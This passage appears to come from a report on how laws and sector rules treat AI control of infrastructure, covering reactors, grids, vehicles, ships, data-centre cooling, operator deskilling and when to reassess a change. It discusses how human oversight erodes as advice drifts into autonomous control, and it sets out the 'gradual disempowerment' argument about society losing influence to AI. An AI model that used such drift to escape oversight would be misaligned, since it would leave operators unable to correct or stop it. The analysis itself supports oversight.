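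The exclusions are broader than they first appear. Four closely follow the EU's exemptions for narrow procedural tasks, improving completed work, preparatory tasks and detecting patterns in decisions, but Montana dropped the EU's condition of proper human review for the last of these. Another exclusion lists spreadsheets, databases, networking, cybersecurity and "similar technologies". The most important exclusion for newer products covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, makes recommendations or generates other content, as long as an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content. A chatbot that recommends which breaker to open would seem to be excluded if it has such a policy. The exclusion less clearly covers a language-model agent that sends the command itself, although its supplier could argue that a command is "other content".

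The act requires little of the owner. The owner develops the policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act sets no deadline, names no agency to enforce the section and provides no penalty. An earlier version of the bill required that someone be able to switch the AI off, but the act does not. The last page of the Montana Legislature's final text still carries the old title, showing "requiring shutdown capabilities" beside the "risk management policy" that replaced it.

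The general part of the act could even make a shutdown rule harder to introduce later. A county that wanted to require a staffed control room wherever AI runs a private water works, for example, might have to show that the rule was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored. The act does list ensuring that AI-controlled facilities have a risk management policy as a compelling interest, but having such a policy is different from staffing a control room. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed right-to-compute measures of their own.

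### California: approval before action

California's Senate Bill 833 took the opposite approach and regulated AI systems at the moment they act. Subject to an exception, it would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor an AI system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. In this report's terms, the bill would have imposed management by consent and turned most covered AI output into advice. It died in committee in August 2026.

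Of the laws and bills described here, this one came closest to the assessor's own question of whether equipment can move without a person's action. Such a rule is hard to apply to systems that act often or quickly. An AI that adjusts the lights at a single junction every 90 seconds proposes 40 changes an hour, and if each takes 90 seconds to check, one person would be fully occupied with one junction. Grid frequency changes too fast for people to approve each adjustment. The effect of the rule therefore depends heavily on how wide its exception is. Agencies have to give up useful automation if the exception is narrow, but widening it allows the fast systems in which nobody can intervene.

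Nor would the rule have guaranteed judgement, since an agency could have met it with an operator who pressed "approve" on everything.

### Should legal duties follow control?

Critics call the definitions both too broad and too narrow. EU lawmakers have already amended theirs once because of complaints that it was too broad, and that criticism still has some merit for a category that includes translation software. High-risk status brings documentation, testing and oversight duties. A supplier may decide that a tool with a small safety benefit isn't worth the paperwork, and control rooms would then miss warnings the tool could have given.

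The opposite complaint is that a system can operate valves and still fall outside the EU's category because its purpose is to save money. The optimiser in the earlier example made overflows five times as frequent without performing any safety function, and a test based on purpose is almost bound to miss that kind of harm.

A serious argument for the narrow test is that plant safety rules already cover the whole installation, however its controller works. Ordinary controllers can also flood a street, and the law relies on these rules rather than treating each controller as a special risk. On this view, an AI law should add duties only where AI takes over protection, and leave the running of the plant to existing rules. The argument is sound for a refinery whose hazard analysis has to cover the control system, including any AI, but much weaker for an installation that no such rule covers. An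 owner who finds that the AI Act doesn't apply therefore still has to check the rules for the sector.

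## Sector rules on who may operate

Long before AI, regulators in several industries set rules on who may operate dangerous equipment. These rules usually assign the job to a person, such as a licensed reactor operator or a ship's master. An owner who wants an AI to do part of that person's job has to work out whether the rule forbids this or was written without AI in mind.

### The controls of a reactor

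American reactor law starts by defining the equipment. eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a reactor's "controls" as apparatus whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. The clearest example of a control is a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, so pulling it out raises the power.

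The conditions that apply to every licence are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*:

- Only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, with an exception for training.
- Anyone who uses other apparatus that may affect reactivity or power needs the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls.
- A licensed operator must be at the controls the whole time the reactor is running.
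- Senior operators direct the others, and a running power reactor must have one in its control room at all times.

A single running power reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site per shift.

If an AI opens the steam valves on the turbine of a pressurised water reactor, more heat is drawn from the cooling water, so cooler water returns to the core. Cooler water is denser and slows neutrons better, which raises the reactor's power. Because the valves affect the power indirectly, they seem to count as apparatus other than controls, and the AI needs an operator's knowledge and consent to adjust them. If the AI moved the control rods, it would be operating the controls themselves.

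The condition doesn't specify whether the operator must consent to each valve movement or can consent to many at once. If the AI adjusts the valves every five minutes, it makes 144 adjustments in a 12-hour shift, and checking each for 90 seconds would take 3.6 hours. The operator might prefer to consent at the start of the shift to any movement within a certain range. The AI would only be giving advice if the operator had to consent to each movement, but standing consent would make the arrangement supervised automation at best.

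Lawyers could also argue about the word "anyone" in the condition, which bars manipulation by anyone without a licence. On a narrow reading, the word doesn't cover software. The definition of "person" in § 50.2 includes individuals, companies and public bodies but not machines, and a reactor's protection system needs no licence to drop the rods into the core. On a broad reading, an AI that chooses how much power to produce is doing an operator's job and can't get the licence the job requires.

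The wording favours the narrow reading. The eCFR text on operators' licences requires a "person" to hold one, and the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) describes the agency's duty under the Atomic Energy Act as licensing the individuals who manipulate the controls. But an owner gains little from winning this argument, because a licensed operator must be at the controls regardless of what moves the control rods.

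The NRC explicitly holds that the existing conditions don't permit load following, in which a plant's output changes automatically in response to outside signals. Suppose a grid company's AI calculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce. The AI may send its figure to a reactor operator, who decides whether to change the power, but it may not change the reactor's output directly. Direct control of this kind would be routine at a gas-fired station.

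### Newer reactor rules

Developers of new reactors can now choose a different framework, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. It still allows only licensed people to manipulate the controls. But under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, anyone using other apparatus that may affect the reactor's power no longer needs an operator's consent, as long as a licensed person is monitoring plant conditions at the time. With that monitoring in place, the turbine AI could make its 144 adjustments without anyone agreeing to them. The rule doesn't specify how quickly the licensed person must be able to intervene, so an assessor still has to measure how quickly they can.

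Part 53 also permits load following if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with stricter limits than usual can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation. The duty to have a licensed person monitor other apparatus doesn't apply during load following.

Suppose the grid company's AI requests full power while one of the reactor's cooling pumps is out of service and the plant can safely produce only 70%. The plant's control system can reject the request without anyone seeing it. Nothing in the load-following rule prevents a learned model from making that decision, although the plant's other safety requirements still apply. An assessor should check what information the decision depends on, because the control system will accept the request if it relies on a sensor that wrongly shows the pump running.

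Under the new staffing rules, owners of Part 53 plants follow a staffing plan that the NRC has approved. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a new category of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on people to limit the accidents considered in licensing. Generally licensed operators run these plants instead of individually licensed operators.

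In May 2026 the NRC proposed a further framework, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. It would call a plant "operator-independent" if radiation doses would stay within a set limit without any action by operators. Its operators would hold a general licence without having to apply to the NRC. Their employer would train and examine them and report their names once a year, and they wouldn't need the medical examination that individually licensed operators must pass. According to the NRC's summary, applicants could also include features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation.

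Even so, only a licensed person could manipulate the controls, and the operators would need a way to shut the reactor down immediately. The NRC expects that operators at some plants may go very long periods without having to shut the reactor down by hand. The general licence would remain valid as long as a person's job might require it. Employers would need a programme to keep operators proficient, and an assessor should ask when each operator last carried out a shutdown, either on the reactor or in a simulator.

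In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public, but a senior or generally licensed operator has to approve it. The proposal explains that the NRC wants a person to keep this power because the agency can't predict every situation a plant might face. Part 53 already contains the approval rule. An AI at such a plant might calculate that exceeding a licensed limit was the safest course, but it couldn't authorise doing so.

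The executive order behind Part 57 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then. In July, the NRC (2026) also proposed revising its requirements for almost every stage of a nuclear plant's life, so the older conditions may have changed.

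### Certified operators on the grid

In North America, NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at certain control centres who operates the high-voltage grid, or directs its operation, in real time. NERC's standard on operators' credentials, PER-003, requires the organisations that run those centres to staff their real-time positions with NERC-certified system operators. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who remains ultimately responsible for it.

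An AI can't be a system operator, even if it passes the certification exam, because it isn't an individual. But PER-003 doesn't stop an AI from opening a circuit breaker. Protective relays have opened breakers automatically for generations, and automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds. The standard governs who staffs the operator's desk, which NERC's fifteen-minute test for cyber assets doesn't address.

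With a certified operator at the desk, the utility using the line-switching AI could probably use either the "approve" button or the two-minute countdown. If it left the desk empty at night, and the desk is a position that PER-003 covers, it would probably be in breach, because the work would continue with no certified operator there. It would be a weak defense to say that the AI has taken over the work and so there is no longer a position to staff. If a trainee needs a certified operator at the same desk, it would be odd for untested software to need nobody.

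A second definition limits what an AI can do through other people. NERC defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel, and power stations generally have to comply with the instructions of their transmission operator. If an AI told a power station to cut its output, the message wouldn't seem to qualify as an Operating Instruction, so the station's duty to comply wouldn't apply. The utility could solve this by having its operator issue the command, but the operator, perhaps after only a few seconds' thought, would then be responsible for a decision the AI had made.

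NERC said in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that operators should have final input on actions that AI generates. A white paper isn't an enforceable standard, and "final input" could mean either that an operator must approve an action or that an operator can veto it. The difference matters most when the operator is too busy to check every plan. Neither approval nor a veto suits frequency control, which is too fast for people. The principle makes most sense for work that operators now do themselves, and for that work it is safer to read it as requiring approval before the AI acts.

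NERC's present rules therefore bar an AI from the role of operator but leave it room to do much of the operator's work.

### Lorries that nobody is watching

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

This is close to autonomous control as defined here, but the Act's test is whether the person intends to intervene, not whether they could do so successfully. Suppose a remote supervisor watches video from a lorry travelling at 25 metres a second, ready to brake. The supervisor takes two seconds to notice a hazard and react, and the lorry covers 50 metres in that time. If a pallet falls onto the road 40 metres ahead, the supervisor can't prevent the collision. Under the Act the lorry isn't travelling autonomously,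 because someone is monitoring it in order to intervene, but under the definition used here it is under autonomous control for hazards that close.

At a freight terminal, one person might look after twelve lorries and respond only when one signals that it is stuck. That person isn't monitoring any of them with a view to immediate intervention, so the lorries are travelling autonomously.

The definition matters because the Act moves responsibility away from the person in the vehicle. The government may authorise a vehicle that can safely and legally travel autonomously, and a company is then responsible for how it drives. While the system is driving, a person in the vehicle who could take the controls is called the "user-in-charge". In general, prosecutors can't charge the user-in-charge with offences arising from how the vehicle drives, but the user-in-charge still has other duties, such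 as making sure it is insured. If a vehicle is authorised to travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed company has to oversee the journey.

The protection can end in the middle of a journey. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take over within a set period. When that period ends, the user-in-charge has a driver's legal responsibilities again, even if they have not touched the wheel. If the period is too short, someone who was legitimately reading a moment earlier could become responsible before they are ready to drive.

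Under a separate 2018 act, the insurer of a vehicle that causes an accident while driving itself pays injured people before fault is settled, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The government planned to have the whole 2024 scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### A ship's master on shore

Committees of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed while preparing a code for autonomous surface ships that every such ship should have a human master responsible for it, however automated it is. The master may be on shore if the technology allows, but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master remains in command even when remote operators steer or monitor the ship from a control centre on land.

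A master can be in command under all three kinds of AI control. A master on shore might approve each change of course, watch the ship steer itself, or be asleep while it crosses an empty ocean. The assessor has to work out how much time the master would have to intervene. Two ships five nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 10 knots each, would meet in 15 minutes. A master who can be at the screen in five minutes has a fair chance of avoiding a collision. In a crowded strait, with ships half a mile apart at the same speeds, the master would have 90 seconds. If the satellite link failed, the master couldn't intervene at all, and the ship would need a safe way to continue or stop by itself.

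In June 2025, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030. The mandatory code would enter into force on 1 January 2032. A voluntary code doesn't bind shipowners unless the country where a ship is registered decides to apply it. For the rest of this decade, whether an owner may operate a ship without a master on board therefore depends mainly on that country and on the countries whose waters the ship enters.

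### The same night under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose an AI runs the equipment overnight while a qualified person sleeps at home, ten minutes from the controls, with an alarm beside the bed.

| Rule | What defines control | Is the arrangement allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors, older conditions | Direct effect on reactivity or power | No, because a licensed operator must be at the controls |
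| US reactors, Part 53 | The same, with staffing set plant by plant | Only if the approved staffing plan permits it and any work that needs a licensed person can wait |
| North American grid | A certified person in the operating position | Probably not, if the standard covers the position |
| UK road vehicles | Equipment drives and nobody monitors in order to intervene | Yes, if the vehicle is authorised to travel without a user-in-charge and a licensed company oversees it |
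| Autonomous ships, IMO approach | Command stays with a human master | Possibly, if ten minutes is soon enough to intervene |

In this report's terms, the equipment in every row is under autonomous control, at least for faults that do harm within ten minutes. The older reactor conditions and the grid standard address this by requiring someone to be present. An inspector can easily verify that, but an operator who is present may still approve everything. The UK Act allows operation with no one present and makes a company responsible for the driving. This approach suits a lorry better than a power grid, which can't pull over and stop as a lorry usually can.

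The maritime approach is the most flexible and the hardest to check. A shipping company can always name a master, but whether the master has the "means to intervene" depends on the traffic, the link to the ship and the number of other ships the master is overseeing. An owner relying on this approach should record the shortest warning time on each part of the route and have the master on watch wherever that time is shorter than the time needed to respond.

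### Blame without control

When a rule names a responsible person, everyone knows whom to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident with an automated system, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little control over what the system did. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her view, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

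One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The operators made the wrong decision, but the designers had given them a misleading display.

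In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for failing to deal with drivers' tendency to stop paying attention to automation. This case is harder to judge because an attentive driver might well have prevented the death, but Uber had designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse.

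Of the laws described here, the UK Act addresses this problem most directly. It protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for driving done by the system, and it makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can safely drive itself without monitoring. Its weak point is the transition demand, which can return responsibility to a person who doesn't yet understand the situation.

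The American reactor and grid rules protect individuals less explicitly. They also place duties on companies: a plant's owner may not let an unlicensed person work the controls, and NERC penalises organisations. But a utility might treat its AI like a trainee under PER-003 and make the certified operator ultimately responsible for the AI's output. The operator would then be answerable even for recommendations that nobody had time to check.

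Under proposed Part 57, the NRC would drop the medical examination for operators of an operator-independent plant because it doesn't expect them to have much influence on radiological safety. That should make it harder to blame them for a release of radiation. But they could also approve emergency departures from the licence, and after an accident investigators would surely ask why they hadn't done so. The plant's owner should make sure that they receive enough information to recognise such an emergency, including on the night shift and when working off site.

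The master on shore is the most exposed, because the IMO's approach keeps one person responsible even when software is steering. There is a good argument for this, since a single identifiable master stops the shipping company, software supplier and control centre from each claiming that another was in charge. But the argument holds only if the master can refuse a voyage, limit what the AI may do, and decline to take on another ship when already busy.

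An owner in any of these sectors can check for the problem before an accident by listing the decisions each named person must answer for, and the time, independent information and authority that person has for each one. If a switching plan takes 90 seconds to check and the operator typically gets 30, the owner should change the task or accept responsibility for it in writing.

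## How advice becomes control over time

A system can move from advice to autonomous control without anyone deciding that it should. At the water tank, people chose to connect the model to the controller and to stop staffing the control room at night. Elsewhere, the same change can happen through smaller steps, each taken for a good reason.

### A year of sensible changes

Suppose the utility begins the year with operators who check each switching plan for 90 seconds and then press "approve".

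| Month | What changes | Why | Category afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Operators approve plans one at a time | The system is new | Advice |
| March | An update lets them approve ten plans at once, which takes about three minutes | Nearly every plan is sound | Advice, with 18 seconds for each plan |
| June | Routine plans go ahead unless someone vetoes them within ten minutes | Operators were approving them all anyway | Supervised automation |
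| September | The veto window shrinks to two minutes | Most vetoes come early | Supervised automation, if the operator is at the screen |
| November | "Routine" now includes lines that supply hospitals | The AI has made no serious mistake on other lines | The same, but a mistake could do more harm |
| Next January | A night operator leaves, and a colleague covers both desks | Recruitment is slow | Autonomous control whenever the colleague is busy at the other desk |

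The category changes in June and again the next January. The June change results from a decision about the AI, but the January change happens because a manager left the post empty, perhaps without knowing that the AI depends on someone sitting there.

The September change shows how good records can support a bad decision. Suppose operators vetoed 50 plans over the summer, 46 of them within two minutes. Shortening the window to two minutes would seem to prevent only four of those vetoes, or 8%. But operators take longest over complicated plans, so those four may have been the most important. The utility should find out what the four plans would have done before it shortens the window.

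Widening the AI's limits can have the same effect as cutting staff. On a quiet night the tank fills at 3 metres an hour, so an alarm at 4 metres gives the operator 20 minutes before the water reaches the rim. The operator usually needs 17. Suppose the company lets the AI fill the tank to 4.3 metres to buy more cheap electricity. The alarm would then sound almost every night, so an engineer raises it to 4.3 metres too. That leaves 14 minutes. The operator is still in the room with the same authority and button, but usually can't stop a flood in time.

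As people come to depend on an AI's output, they become slower to switch it off. In the first year, switching off the tank's AI for a night costs almost nothing. By the third year, the company has electricity contracts based on the AI's filling plan, and a night without it costs $5,000 in penalties. If an operator sees a one-in-five chance that leaving the AI on will cause a $20,000 flood, the expected loss is $4,000. That justifies switching off the AI in the first year, but by the third year it makes financial sense to wait because the penalties exceed the expected loss.

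### Google's data centres

The best-documented move from advice to direct control was deliberate. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment. DeepMind, Google's AI research company, and Google's data centre staff had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set predicted power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't take the building outside its operating limits.

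In a test at one working data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. That reduced the building's overhead (all the energy that doesn't go to the computers) by 15%. If a data centre used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut would save 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6% of the total.

Two years later, the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say the idea came from the operators. The operators had learned some useful practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

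In the 2018 system, the AI reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions, and picks those that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions and carries them out. A person who spent 90 seconds checking each of the 288 sets of actions chosen in a day would need more than seven hours.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

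- The AI discards actions when it has low confidence in them.
- Software checks each action against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checks it again.
- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is violating the safety constraints.
- If it does violate them, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
- Transfers of control are smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
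- The AI and the data centre stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over if the AI is switched off.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Only the last of these relies on a person noticing a problem. The others resemble the fixed limits and fallback controls that an assessor would want around any learned controller.

Over nine months, the reported saving grew from 12% to around 30%, while the training examples increased from about 12 million to more than 80 million. The 30% measures energy per unit of cooling at several sites against past performance, while the earlier 40% came from one site, so the lower figure isn't a decline. Google had also kept the new system within a narrower operating range for safety. Gamble and Gao credit the additional data for the improvement, but they don't compare these sites with similar ones that stayed under conventional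 control.

Google describes the operators as supervising the AI. The system is supervised automation if someone is watching and can switch modes before the servers overheat, but Gamble and Gao report neither how long that would take nor how often operators have stepped in. One operator was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. Operators may need time to recognise a bad strategy if the AI's strategies can surprise them. Google planned to widen the AI's limits as the technology matured, and each time it did, someone would need to check again whether the operators still had enough time to step in.

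The approach was later tested in other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live experiments at two sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. Reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that earn a high score, produced energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the first site was a university's cooling plant, the second was a building with shops, apartments and a clinic, and the savings were measured against Trane's existing control rules.

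The survey describes the agent as one that "recommends" set points, but the agent sends them to the building's controllers, which follow them. This report therefore classifies them as written set points rather than advice. When the agent finds no safe action, it returns control to the conventional rules. The survey counts the two trials as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that system may have used predictive control instead.

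Google made this change openly and added new safeguards, so it isn't an example of unnoticed drift. But it shows that pressure to delegate can come from the operators themselves, who found carrying out the advice a burden. A less careful owner could have relieved them by giving the model a login.

### What happens to unused skill

An owner whose system has drifted into autonomous control can return to manual operation only if someone still knows how. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this becomes harder over time. Experienced process operators change a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner. That operator will probably have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more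 skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted that manual operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation. The first operators to monitor automatic systems could also draw on years of manual work, experience that later generations would lack.

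As staff leave, a company can lose the ability to run the tank without the AI. Suppose ten operators, two on each of five shifts, can do so now. Each year 15% of the operators leave, and the company trains their replacements only to use the AI. After five years, about four of the original ten remain, so at least one shift has nobody who can run the tank without the AI.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time on every shift, or training them on a simulator if that wasn't practical. The most reliable automatic systems might then need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice from real faults.

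Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence on which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though few practised flying without any aids.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. When the experimenters made the altimeter lag and disabled the warning for it, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their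 assigned altitude.

Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors. Watching the automation closely may therefore help preserve these skills, but the experiment shows only a correlation. Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost. Their results suggest that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about well-learned physical skills but right about knowledge. An operator at the tank will probably remember how to close the valve, and is more likely to have trouble working out the level needed before the morning peak.

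Practice doesn't always help. Pilots who said they sometimes trained for puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots on the three instrument failures in the experiment, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults. Operators at a utility that rehearses the same AI failure every year could likewise be no better at handling other failures.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without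 the AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The decline may have other causes. The mix of patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou notes that statistical adjustment probably didn't remove every difference. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, adds that the season or an existing trend could have contributed. The review found no other study with direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' unaided skill.

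A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. The trial was large enough for its results to make a lasting decline as steep as the Polish one unlikely in either group, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

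Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that could explain the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would reassure hospital managers who plan to withdraw their AI, but it helps less in a control room. Like the Polish doctors, an operator who takes over from a failing AI was relying on it until recently, and the operator has no time to regain any lost skill.

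These studies justify testing operators' unaided skill regularly, but none of them involved a power grid or a waterworks, so they don't show how fast that skill fades in a control room.

### Small handovers across a whole society

Some researchers fear that many such changes could add up to a loss of human influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying its instructions.

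The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need their work. A government that needs staff to run its power stations has to keep those staff willing to work, and one funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive.

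If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, such as a company's incentive to profit at the public's expense. Problems then spread from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to shape the laws that should restrain them. By the end of this process, people could be unable to command resources or affect their own future. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be effectively irreversible.

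Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a main cause of the problem, since companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose to rivals that don't. One objection is that competition also protects people, because an owner can drop an AI that serves its customers badly. The pressure to reduce oversight will vary across infrastructure. Power stations often compete on price, but a town's water company usually has no rival and can afford to keep its human operators if its regulator lets it recover the cost.

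Regulation is a stronger safeguard in some sectors. American reactor rules have kept licensed operators at the controls through decades of automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that states face the same incentives as companies, and that relying on the state to correct the economy makes everyone more dependent on the state staying accountable. The newer reactor rules offer some support for both views, because they still require licensed operators but require their consent less often. The NRC also has a technical reason for requiring it less often, since some new designs depend less on operators for safety.

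People and companies own the AI and can give it orders, but that does not settle who is in charge. People could keep their wealth and still lose their say over what the economy does, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". Receiving dividends from a power company does not make a shareholder any better able to judge a switching plan. Owners do keep the right to replace the managers or switch off the system, which is valuable as long as they can tell when to use it.

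There is good evidence that individual plants can reverse delegation. Google's operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the tank's old controller still works. But reversal gets harder as skills and alternatives disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it, which could happen before AI can do the job well.

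Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out conflict. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that could slow it, such as organised opposition. Jedlička thinks people interpret what is happening to them and act on it, so the course of events could branch, reverse or change abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect economic pressure to weaken the politics and culture through which people would resist. Jedlička is right that they give resistance too small a role, but resistance can fail. Jedlička also expects serious disruption, though of another kind.

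A public dispute in November 2026 showed some of this resistance. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for people to keep agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson said Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

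In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro reads the reply as separating the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more work and make more decisions independently. Infrastructure mostly raises the second question, but the two can overlap. An AI that decides which districts lose power during a shortage performs a technical task, but it also decides who goes without heating.

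Infrastructure evidence supports the early steps of the argument better than the later ones. Google's case shows that pressure to delegate exists even without a competitor. The evidence on fading skills is mixed but serious enough to act on. The infrastructure cases offer little evidence that losses in one sector spread to others or become permanent. A single water company whose staff have forgotten how to run its tank can hire and train people within a year or two. Recovery would be much harder if the staff of every water company in a country had forgotten at the same time, because nobody would be left to teach the new staff.

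### When to reassess

Chemical plants and refineries already have a procedure for catching risky changes, called management of change. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA requires it at sites that hold large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals. Before such a site changes its technology, equipment or procedures, it has to consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The site must also inform and train affected staff before the change takes effect.

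Under this procedure, someone would have had to work out how moving the tank's alarm from 4 to 4.3 metres affected safety. They would have found that the change left only 14 minutes for a 17-minute response. Most water tanks fall outside OSHA's rule, but any owner can adopt the method.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. A supplier may describe a retrained model as a replacement in kind because it has the same name and connections. But the retrained model may choose different set points in the same conditions, and there is usually no written specification detailed enough to show that it won't, so owners should treat it as a change.

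Staffing changes are easier to miss because OSHA's list doesn't name them, although the agency has said that reorganisations and staffing changes can require the procedure if they affect plant safety. Changes in habits are even harder to notice, because no one fills in a form when operators begin to approve plans after ten seconds instead of 90. An owner therefore needs measurements that trigger a review when they cross a threshold. No standard sets these thresholds for AI, so the ones below are starting points for the utility.

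| What to track | What should trigger a reassessment |
|---|---|
| Override rate: how often operators reject or reverse the AI's plans | A halving or doubling over three months |
| Review time per decision | A median below half the time a proper check takes, or any use of batch approval |
| Date of each operator's last manual run | More than three months ago |
| Staff able to run the equipment without the AI | Any shift with fewer than two |
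| Write access | Any new account, permission or program that can change a set point or move equipment |
| Limits, alarm settings and veto windows | Any change |
| Systems that use the AI's output | Any new one, or a rise in the cost of switching the AI off for a day |

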